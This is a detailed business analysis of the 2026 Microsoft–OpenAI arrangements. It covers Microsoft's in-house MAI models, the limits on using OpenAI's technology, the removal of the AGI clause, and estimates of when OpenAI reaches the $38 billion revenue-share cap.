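By July 2026, Microsoft was using its own MAI (Microsoft AI) models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps, according to Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, gave cost as the reason. Microsoft had, however, just stopped paying royalties on OpenAI's models.

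*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Microsoft keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner whenever its own model answers a request. This is a good explanation for replacing Anthropic's models, which Microsoft presumably pays for by use, but not for replacing OpenAI's, because Microsoft no longer had such a payment to make to OpenAI after April.

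The better explanation is that large models need a lot of computing. Nadella said in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model, matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at significantly lower cost. He also said that MAI models had cut GPU costs by up to 84 percent for images in PowerPoint and by 89 percent for voice in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's sales and customer service software. He didn't name the models they replaced.

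Microsoft was also short of computing capacity. In April, Hood expected the shortage to last at least through 2026 and said Microsoft had to divide new capacity between Azure customers, its own apps and its research. If a smaller model needs fewer GPUs to write spreadsheet formulas, Microsoft can rent the freed GPUs to customers. It then gains the rent, which may well be more than the cost of running the chips.

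For harder work, Microsoft combines models from different suppliers. Nadella described generating something in Excel with Anthropic's Opus model and checking it with OpenAI's Codex. This makes sense because two models trained by different companies are less likely to make the same mistake. Copilot's Critique and Council features also use several models on one request. Microsoft can do this because it keeps the "harness", the software that gives a model its documents, tools and memory, separate from the model. Nadella told analysts in July that this made "every model" substitutable. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* also quotes him giving a reason unrelated to cost: "You can't be subject to the refusals of one model."

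Microsoft sells the same mix of models to its customers through Foundry, its Azure service for building AI software. By April, more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, and the number who had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in three months.

The MAI models have improved quickly. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 17, 2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price. That is the price customers pay, and Microsoft's own saving would depend on what each model costs to run, which the company did not publish.

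### May Microsoft train competing models with OpenAI's technology?

The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Microsoft's contract before October 2025 barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Suleyman later confirmed that there had been a restriction. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that under the old contract Microsoft had concentrated on supplying computing power, refining OpenAI's models and building only smaller models of its own. Suleyman said that Microsoft now "needs to be self-sufficient in AI."

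Under the October agreement, Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and the announcement mentioned no limit on computing for that work. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to do so, however, its models are "subject to compute thresholds" until AGI is declared. Each threshold is presumably a ceiling on how much computing Microsoft may put into such a model.

This term suggests that Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology to train its own models, at least below the size limit, since a limit would be pointless if the contract banned such training altogether. But the companies announced the limit only for developing AGI, and they didn't explain how to tell an AGI project from ordinary work, such as building a better programming model. The contract may also contain other restrictions on competing products.

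They didn't publish the thresholds either. In October 2025, OpenAI described them as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". "Size" could refer to the number of chips in a cluster or to the total calculations in a training run. Either way, a fixed limit becomes more restrictive as leading systems grow. If the limit were ten times the size of the leading systems of October 2025, and the leading developers quadrupled the size of their systems every year, they would pass it after about 20 months, in mid-2027. Microsoft would then have to stop using OpenAI's IP in its largest AGI models or accept that they would be smaller than its competitors'. If the limit were a hundred times as large as those 2025 systems, the leading developers wouldn't pass it until early 2029. It is also unclear whether the thresholds still apply after the April amendment.

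Microsoft can avoid the issue by not using OpenAI's technology, and it has emphasized that its models are its own work. Microsoft AI (2026) writes in its technical report that it trained the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model to imitate another, for example on millions of the other's answers. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* explains that this is cheaper and faster. The article overstates the drawback when it says that the new model is limited to what the original can do, because further training can take it past the original.

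Microsoft's claim is also narrower than it may sound. Bouchard's *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* notes that the later stages of training still used artificial training environments and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of a related model. Neither contradicts the claim about third parties. More important for the license, a company can avoid distillation and still use a competitor's confidential methods. The claim doesn't rule out that Microsoft's engineers learned something useful from OpenAI's research IP, to which they had a contractual right.

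Microsoft uses its knowledge of OpenAI's models to evaluate its own. On October 15, 2026, it announced that MAI-Base-2 had finished pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, but uses only 80 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Ehsan reports that Microsoft trained it on about 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days. Suleyman told staff the same day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the pre-trained model behind GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter of the computing. He said that Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类* (2026), which relayed a *Business Insider* story. Few other developers could have made that comparison, since OpenAI doesn't normally let competitors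 examine a model before it becomes a product.

Suleyman was more modest in public five weeks later. On November 22, he said Microsoft's model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, and placed it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8.

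Microsoft has a commercial reason to keep OpenAI's technology out of MAI-Base-2. Ehsan reports that Microsoft plans to license the model's weights to "trusted partners" through Foundry. If those weights were derived from OpenAI's, Microsoft might need OpenAI's permission to share them, and might have to withdraw the model when its own license from OpenAI ended.

### What happens after 2032?

Nobody has said publicly what Microsoft must do when the license ends, and neither company has announced an option to renew. The phrase "through 2032" could mean that Microsoft will lose the right to use any OpenAI model and have to remove them all from its products, or that it will stop receiving new models but keep those it already has. Nadella's comment that Microsoft would have access "all the way to '32" fits the first meaning a little better, although he may only have been repeating the date. The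 Decoder reported that Microsoft had wanted rights beyond 2030. The October agreement extended its rights to models and products by two years.

If Microsoft could keep the old models after the license ends, their value would probably fall quickly. On its earnings call for the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft said it aimed for its MAI models to come close to the best models three to six months after those came out, while costing far less to train, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. If it meets that goal in 2032, then by the middle of 2033 it would have a model nearly as good as one OpenAI released on the last day of the license. Microsoft's recent record is roughly in line with this goal. It announced MAI-Base-2 about 14 weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, though it had not yet turned the model into a product, and by then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

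A model can still be useful after better ones are released. A company that summarizes claims letters with a 2032 model may still be happy with it in 2034. If Microsoft had built many products around that model, suddenly having to replace it would be expensive. Keeping the harness separate from the model makes the change easier, but each product would still need testing with the new model.

Old models can also become expensive to keep using, even without a royalty. In 2026 Microsoft already found it cheaper to use a small model of its own for common Excel tasks than to run GPT-5.6, even though it paid only for the computing. By 2034 a royalty-free model from 2032 might also cost more to run than the alternatives. Microsoft's biggest loss would be the supply of new models, which it would have to buy at OpenAI's price, get from someone else or make itself.

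## What became of the clause about artificial general intelligence?

OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the AGI clause in two steps. Originally, Microsoft's license covered only technology that fell short of AGI. In October 2025 the companies extended it to models built after AGI, and in April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments independent of AGI. They have not said what happened to the expert panel that was supposed to verify AGI, or to two lesser terms that depended on AGI.

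### The original idea

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) treats this phrase as the clause's first public appearance. According to a passage that Cryptonewz quotes, OpenAI later explained on its website that its nonprofit board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms did not apply to AGI.

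If OpenAI had released two models and its board had judged the second to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept using the first in Word and Excel but would have had no right to the second.

OpenAI excluded AGI from the license because of its mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. When it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI said it had designed the company to put this mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". The cap on investors' profits served the same purpose. Investors could profit from the technology that led to AGI, but the nonprofit would control AGI itself.

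In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine jokingly imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running the company for humanity, leaving the investors with no legal recourse. The published terms allowed something close to this.

### A definition in dollars

The charter's definition is hard to use in a contract. Lawyers would have to agree on which jobs count, what "most" means and how to compare a model with a person who does the job for years.

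In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

This definition makes little sense as a description of intelligence, because a narrow system that did one job very profitably could meet it, while a system that could do any job but cost too much to run would not. It makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would not lose its license until the technology could earn enough to cover everything Microsoft was owed.

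The reported test required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have tried to pass it with a forecast before earning them, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast. The companies did not publish the contract, so it is unclear how the test fitted with the board's power to decide. The board may have been free to declare AGI only after OpenAI passed the test.

### The 2025 dispute over who decides

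In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. That was awkward for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could still end Microsoft's licenses in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Microsoft also had no ready substitute. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, report that the contract restricted Microsoft's own work on AGI and limited the size of the models it could train.

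Both chief executives played down the concept of AGI, even though so much depended on it. The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had dismissed companies' claims to have reached an AGI milestone in February. Nadella's skepticism suited Microsoft's interests, since the company would have lost a great deal if OpenAI had made such a claim.

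Under the October compromise, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also reduced the consequences of a verified declaration. The first column below relies on OpenAI's own description of the older terms.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI's board, reportedly with a profit test | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not announced |
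| Effect on Microsoft's license to models and products | License does not cover AGI | License continues but stops being exclusive | None; already non-exclusive |
| Effect on Microsoft's right to research IP | License does not cover AGI | Right ends, if it has not already expired in 2030 | Not announced |
| Effect on OpenAI's revenue share | Does not apply to AGI | Ends | None |
| Effect on API exclusivity | Does not apply to AGI | Ends | None; already ended |
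| Effect on limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP to build AGI | Unclear | Limits end | Not announced |

The companies never announced who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what evidence they would consider. As described, the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so it protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but nobody could use it to force an overdue one.

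The panel would also have needed a definition of AGI. On February 27, 2026, two months before the amendment, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for judging it had not changed since October, but they did not give the definition. It is very unlikely to have been the old formula word for word, because that formula referred to a maximum profit, and OpenAI's conversion had removed the cap on investors' returns. The companies might have kept the $100 billion as a fixed number or written something new.

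### Is the clause gone?

Most commentators thought the April amendment had ended the clause. They based this on one phrase in the announcement, that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley wrote that the AGI condition "is gone". Willison qualified the same conclusion with "as far as I can tell" and noted that The Verge agreed. Ars Technica was more careful, calling the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause, and Siegler called the end of the clause the "easy read" of the announcement.

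The commentators are right about the money and the exclusivity, because AGI can no longer stop OpenAI's payments or end exclusive rights that Microsoft has already given up. Microsoft's license to models and products has a fixed end date, but it already had one in October.

The companies have not said what happened to the rest of the clause. If they abolished the expert panel, Microsoft's right to research IP presumably now lasts through 2030 whatever OpenAI builds. If they kept the panel, OpenAI could still end that right early by declaring AGI and persuading the experts, but this would also lift the limits on how much computing Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

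The best evidence that nothing remains of the clause came on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing, a reporter asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Tech Trenches, a blog critical of OpenAI, quotes him as saying more directly that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The blog credits Axios, but the quote does not appear in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

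Brockman would know what the contract requires, but he was answering a reporter's question and may have been thinking only of the payments. Still, he was probably right about the whole clause. OpenAI and Microsoft said in April that they wanted to simplify their agreement, and it would be odd to keep a panel of experts mainly to decide when Microsoft's research rights expire.

### The case for fixed dates

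Under the October agreement, declaring AGI would have made OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense. At the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would have saved $2 billion on every $10 billion of later revenue if the panel had found that AGI had been reached. Outsiders therefore had a reason to distrust what either company said about how close AGI was.

Critics of the October agreement had made many of these arguments before the companies changed it. The Decoder complained that billions of dollars depended on shifting definitions. It noted that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* similarly complained that developers kept changing the criteria for AGI.

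Reaction to the change in April was favorable but brief. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* called the old clause "slightly surreal" and the new deal "a lot less weird". Quartz said Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before working out its obligations, though under the October terms the expert panel would have made that assessment and the payments at stake were OpenAI's. The change still helps both companies, which can now plan through 2030 without guessing what the panel might decide.

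The Astra launch was an early test of the new arrangement. Brockman said at the briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and ended it with "Welcome to the AGI era." His opinion had no known effect on the contract. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had to ask whether OpenAI was preparing to stop its payments.

An expert panel would have had difficulty deciding whether Astra qualified as AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The panel would have had to decide which result counted, and then whether a puzzle test is good evidence of the ability to do economically valuable work.

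But fixed dates did not make OpenAI more careful about the term AGI. AGI Society found that Brockman gave no definition or test for his claim. Tech Trenches adds that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks in 44 occupations and the closest thing it has to a measure of AGI as its charter defines it. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to talk about AGI, since it was selling a new model and had filed for an IPO three months earlier. Siegler concluded that AGI had become "a marketing term".

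### The case that OpenAI gave up a safeguard

Few people have argued in print that removing the clause was a loss. The personal blog monkfrom.earth comes close. It describes the original clause as "a hedge against the success case", meaning that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would lose its license and OpenAI would keep the technology. The blog argues that each later redefinition made the concept less meaningful, until it had no legal effect.

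OpenAI's nonprofit had good reason to want a way to withhold a system that could do most human work, because it has no authority over what Microsoft does with a model once Microsoft has the weights.

But OpenAI gave up most of that power when it extended the license in October 2025, and it did not describe the safety guardrails that were supposed to apply. The April amendment mainly changed who gets paid. Even the original clause was a limited safeguard, because it didn't stop OpenAI from building a dangerous system or selling it to others. If The Information was right about the profit test, OpenAI might also have built a very powerful system long before it could invoke the clause.

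The nonprofit has other forms of control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. The page no longer mentions a decision by the board about AGI. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

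The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer calls this a real power but worries that the committee's four volunteer members will face immense commercial pressure not to use it. By contrast, OpenAI stood to gain financially by invoking the AGI clause, which made a false declaration more tempting but also made the board more likely to act if OpenAI did achieve AGI.

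Halting a release might not keep a model from Microsoft either, because Microsoft's research rights cover models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. If the panel no longer exists, OpenAI may have lost its only announced way to end those rights early.

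## How much will OpenAI pay Microsoft, and what does the cap change?

If press reports of the rate and the cap are right, OpenAI will pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until the end of 2030 or until the payments total $38 billion, whichever comes first. If its sales stayed at their autumn 2026 level, OpenAI would pay about $10 billion a year and reach the cap in early 2030. If it grows as fast as it hopes, it will reach the cap in 2028, and the cap will save it more than $90 billion. Microsoft has also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. Those payments came to about $300 million in 2025, though they might have been much larger by now had they continued.

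### What each company paid before April 2026

The Verge gives the fullest description of the old arrangement, which Zitron quotes in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*. Microsoft received 20 percent of what OpenAI earned from ChatGPT and its API. Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, and it seems to have shared some revenue from its search engine, Bing, which uses OpenAI's technology.

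The April amendment ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI but kept OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The table shows what each company owes the other when a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model.

| Who makes the $100 sale? | Before April 27, 2026 | Since then | Once OpenAI reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through ChatGPT or its own API | OpenAI pays Microsoft $20 | OpenAI pays Microsoft $20 | No payment |
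| Microsoft, through Azure | Microsoft pays OpenAI $20 | No payment | No payment |
| AWS | OpenAI could not sell its API this way | OpenAI pays Microsoft up to $20 | No payment |

The Azure row shows that OpenAI has a new reason to care where customers buy its models. As far as the announced terms show, it now earns nothing when a business buys them from Microsoft, but keeps most of the money from a sale through AWS or its own API. That may be why OpenAI named AWS but not Azure when it announced where to get GPT-6 Astra.

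The best figures for the payments come from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion that year and received $303 million from Microsoft. Twenty percent of OpenAI's revenue is $2.6 billion, so if it owed the full 20 percent, it was paying Microsoft between eight and nine times as much as it received.

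OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft for 2025 totaled $17.2 billion, most of it apparently for computing. The revenue share was probably about 15 percent of that total. The $38 billion cap applies only to the revenue share, so OpenAI's cloud bills, including its $250 billion Azure commitment, do not count toward it.

Other leaked documents, reported by Zitron, give much lower figures for the revenue share. They show that Microsoft received $493.8 million from OpenAI in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. At a 20 percent share, the 2024 payments imply OpenAI revenue of about $2.5 billion, well below the $3.7 billion in the audited accounts. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* cites a source who said the leaked figures are net, because Microsoft subtracts what it owes OpenAI for Bing and Azure sales before recording the rest.

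That explanation fits 2024 better than 2025. Twenty percent of OpenAI's $3.7 billion revenue in 2024 is $740 million, so Microsoft would have subtracted about $246 million, which is plausible given the $303 million it paid a year later. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reportedly had $4.3 billion of revenue and should have owed $860 million, but the leaked figure is $454.7 million. The difference of about $405 million is more than the accounts show Microsoft paying OpenAI in the whole year. OpenAI may have owed no share on some of its revenue, or the $303 million may leave out amounts that Microsoft deducted instead of paying. Neither company has confirmed the leaked numbers, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, so the $303 million is only a rough guide to what Microsoft has stopped paying.

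### The $38 billion cap

The Information reported on May 11, 2026, that the cap was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft responded to its requests for comment. The 20 percent rate is better established, since several outlets had reported it for years. In April a source told CNBC that the rate would not change, according to Quartz.

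By coincidence, OpenAI's November 2025 computing contract with AWS is also worth $38 billion, but the two have nothing to do with each other.

The Information calculated that OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 without the cap, and that the new deal would save it $97 billion. At a 20 percent revenue share, $135 billion corresponds to $675 billion of revenue. OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue and owe Microsoft no share of the remaining $485 billion. Its payments would average 5.6 percent of the full $675 billion.

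OpenAI is likely to save at most $97 billion, because it would have to meet its own long-term revenue goals to save that much. The figure also assumes that a finding of AGI would not have ended the payments before 2030.

OpenAI had been trying to reduce the payments for some time. While negotiating the October 2025 terms, it told some shareholders that the share of revenue it gave to Microsoft and other commercial partners would fall from just under 20 percent to about 8 percent by the end of the decade, The Information reported. OpenAI expected this to let it keep more than $50 billion of additional revenue. It eventually got a cap instead of a lower rate. If OpenAI meets its goals, the cap would save it nearly twice as much as the planned reduction, though part of the difference may come from higher revenue forecasts.

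The cap saves OpenAI nothing until it has paid $38 billion at the full rate, whereas a lower rate would have reduced its payments immediately.

### When would OpenAI reach it?

OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue for September 2026 was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI was taking in about $4 billion a month. Its revenue for all of 2026 will be lower than $50 billion because it recorded only $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. A reasonable guess for the full year is $35 billion.

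The table assumes that the cap counts everything OpenAI owes for 2026 onward, including $7 billion for 2026. From 2027, it uses a starting figure of $50 billion that stays flat, grows by 25 percent a year or grows by 50 percent a year.

| | Flat | 25 percent growth | 50 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2027 | $50 billion | $63 billion | $75 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 | $50 billion | $122 billion | $253 billion |
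| Owed for 2026–2030 without a cap | $47 billion | $79 billion | $129 billion |
| OpenAI reaches the cap | Early 2030 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| Saving from the cap | $9 billion | $41 billion | $91 billion |

The right-hand column is close to OpenAI's own goals, since its $129 billion is not far below The Information's $135 billion. It requires OpenAI to be five times as large in 2030 as it was in September 2026. That would be slower than its recent growth, as its annualized revenue was only $20 billion at the start of 2026.

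OpenAI had grown so much by the autumn of 2026 that it would reach the cap on its total payments without growing any further, as the flat column shows. To stay below the cap, its revenue would have to average less than about $39 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, more than a fifth below its September level. OpenAI will therefore probably pay the full $38 billion, and its growth will determine how soon.

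PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, also expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028. Its June analysis, *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), estimates that the cap will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion of the $108 billion to $135 billion it would otherwise have owed. These figures are based on OpenAI's own revenue projections and fit the fastest-growth column.

They don't fit a more cautious projection in the same analysis, of roughly $62 billion of revenue in 2028. Rolfes puts OpenAI's target for 2026 at about $30 billion. Even if OpenAI also took in $62 billion in 2027, it would owe only $31 billion for the three years and would not reach the cap until 2029. Reaching the cap in 2028 therefore depended on optimistic assumptions when Rolfes published the analysis. It looks more likely now, because by September OpenAI was already selling at four-fifths of the pace Rolfes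 projected for 2028.

Rolfes also estimates that OpenAI's revenue-share cost for the first quarter of 2026 was only 5 percent of revenue, or about $300 million, instead of the $1.1 billion that 20 percent would give, and attributes this to "cap mechanics". This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, because OpenAI and Microsoft announced the cap after that quarter had ended and said the percentage would stay the same. Rolfes may have spread the $38 billion evenly over all the revenue OpenAI expects through 2030, which gives a similar rate of 5.6 percent. That would be an estimate of the accounting cost, not of the cash OpenAI sent to Microsoft.

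### Do earlier payments count?

Neither company has said when payments began counting toward the $38 billion cap. A "total cap" could cover every payment since OpenAI started sharing revenue, or only those after April 27, 2026.

The date when the count starts has little effect on when OpenAI reaches the cap, because its revenue was much smaller before 2026. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.4 billion for 2024 and 2025 together, and its earlier revenue was small. If those payments count, OpenAI reaches the cap sooner than it would with a count starting in January 2026, by about four months with flat sales or two months with 50 percent growth. If the count starts only with the amendment, the roughly $1.6 billion owed for the first four months of 2026 is excluded, and OpenAI reaches the cap a month or two later.

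### Counting partners' sales in full or net

The definition of revenue could matter more. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross counting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net counting). Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

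The two methods give very different figures. In September 2026, Axios, Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. In October they corrected this to about $50 billion. Sources told Mills that with the larger number, OpenAI was trying to "gross up" its revenue for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's.

OpenAI is unlikely to owe Microsoft a share of the whole $70 billion a year, because much of the extra $20 billion is probably Microsoft's own sales. If OpenAI did owe 20 percent of the full amount, it would pay $14 billion a year instead of $10 billion. With flat sales, it would then reach the cap in early 2029, about a year sooner than in the table.

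The arithmetic supports this. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis that KSL cites. If AWS kept a similar cut of OpenAI's sales and OpenAI recorded the rest, a $20 billion difference between gross and net would require $125 billion of annual sales through AWS, which is impossible for a company with $50 billion of revenue. Sales through Google can't explain the gap either, because Google hadn't yet launched OpenAI's models in September. But Microsoft now keeps everything a customer pays on Azure, so the entire sale would appear in a gross figure and none of it in a net one. Neither company has published a breakdown, but it would be odd for OpenAI to pay Microsoft 20 percent of money that Microsoft had collected and kept.

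The revenue share also covers sales through other clouds, but the companies haven't said whether those sales are counted gross or net. Suppose a customer buys $100 of OpenAI usage from AWS, and Amazon keeps $16. OpenAI would owe Microsoft $20 under gross counting, leaving it with $64, or $16.80 under net counting, leaving it with $67.20.

The same question applies to other kinds of revenue. The Verge's description covers ChatGPT and the API, but OpenAI now also sells ads in ChatGPT. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, put that business at $1 billion of annualized revenue in August 2026, and Rolfes reports that OpenAI hopes to reach $100 billion by 2030. If ad revenue were exempt, a fast-growing OpenAI might take noticeably longer to reach the cap. But it would be strange not to count money from ads in ChatGPT as revenue from ChatGPT.

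The cap makes these definitions less important. If OpenAI is going to pay the full $38 billion anyway, a broader definition only makes it pay sooner. Similarly, each extra $100 that OpenAI sells through AWS would have earned Microsoft up to $20 without a cap, but now it only brings forward a payment that Microsoft was probably going to receive anyway.

### The plan to spread out the payments

In October 2025, Microsoft said that OpenAI's revenue-share payments "will be made over a longer period of time", in a passage that Zitron quotes. This seems to mean that OpenAI could put off part of what it owed each year. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* reports that OpenAI projected more than $13 billion of revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft, with some of the burden deferred to later years. (Sacra gives 2032 as the end date for the payments, but that is the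 date for Microsoft's license.)

The companies didn't mention the payment schedule in April, so it is unclear whether OpenAI may still defer payments. If it can, it may run up a total of $38 billion in obligations to Microsoft before it has paid that much.

Deferring payments could even change the total. If OpenAI's sales stayed flat and it paid half of what it owed each year at once and the other half three years later, it would have paid about $32 billion by the end of 2030. If "through 2030" means that payments stop after that date, Microsoft would never receive the $6 billion OpenAI still owed. Microsoft is very unlikely to have agreed to that, and the phrase more naturally means that OpenAI must still make later payments on revenue it earned by 2030.

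The accounts show little sign of long deferrals so far. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron, but only $58 million of that was due more than a year later. The October agreement was then two months old, so the deferrals may have started afterward. Prior (2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion by June 30, 2026. That increase could include deferred revenue share, but OpenAI's cloud bills were also rising, and Microsoft doesn't report the two separately.

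### Who came out ahead?

Microsoft loses whatever the cap saves OpenAI. But it also keeps the share of its Azure sales that it used to pay OpenAI, and nobody outside the two companies knows how large those payments would have become.

A low estimate assumes that Microsoft's payments to OpenAI would have stayed at 2.3 percent of OpenAI's revenue, as in 2025, when Microsoft paid $303 million. A high estimate assumes that the whole $20 billion difference between OpenAI's gross and net revenue came from Azure. Microsoft would then have owed OpenAI 20 percent of that, or $4 billion a year, and more if Azure's sales grew along with OpenAI's. The actual figure is probably between the two. The table applies both estimates to 2027 through 2030 and adds a case in which OpenAI's revenue falls to $30 billion a year.

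| OpenAI's revenue from 2027 | Microsoft loses through the cap | Microsoft saves by not paying OpenAI | Net result for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to $30 billion | $0 | $3–10 billion | Gains $3–10 billion |
| Flat at $50 billion | $9 billion | $5–16 billion | Between a $4 billion loss and a $7 billion gain |
| Grows 25 percent a year | $41 billion | $8–29 billion | Loses $12–33 billion |
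| Grows 50 percent a year | $91 billion | $14–49 billion | Loses $42–77 billion |

If OpenAI does badly, Microsoft comes out ahead, because OpenAI never reaches the cap and Microsoft still saves the money it would have paid OpenAI. If OpenAI's sales stay flat, the result is close to even. With any substantial growth, OpenAI comes out ahead, and its advantage increases the faster it grows.

Microsoft gets some of this back as a shareholder. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so if each dollar that stays in OpenAI makes the company worth a dollar more, Microsoft recovers about 25 cents. That would reduce its largest loss in the table from $77 billion to about $58 billion. Microsoft might recover less, since OpenAI could spend the money badly or issue more shares and shrink Microsoft's stake.

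The table's comparison is also based on the old payments being certain to last until 2030, but Microsoft did not have that certainty before April. If the expert panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, Microsoft would have collected about $7 billion for that year and nothing for later ones. How much it gave up in April therefore depends partly on how likely it thought such a finding was.

The cap does not reduce what OpenAI owes in 2026 or 2027, when it most needs cash, so the gains come later. Rolfes calculates that OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, and cites company projections from February that it will burn through $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Losing Microsoft's payments makes those years slightly harder.

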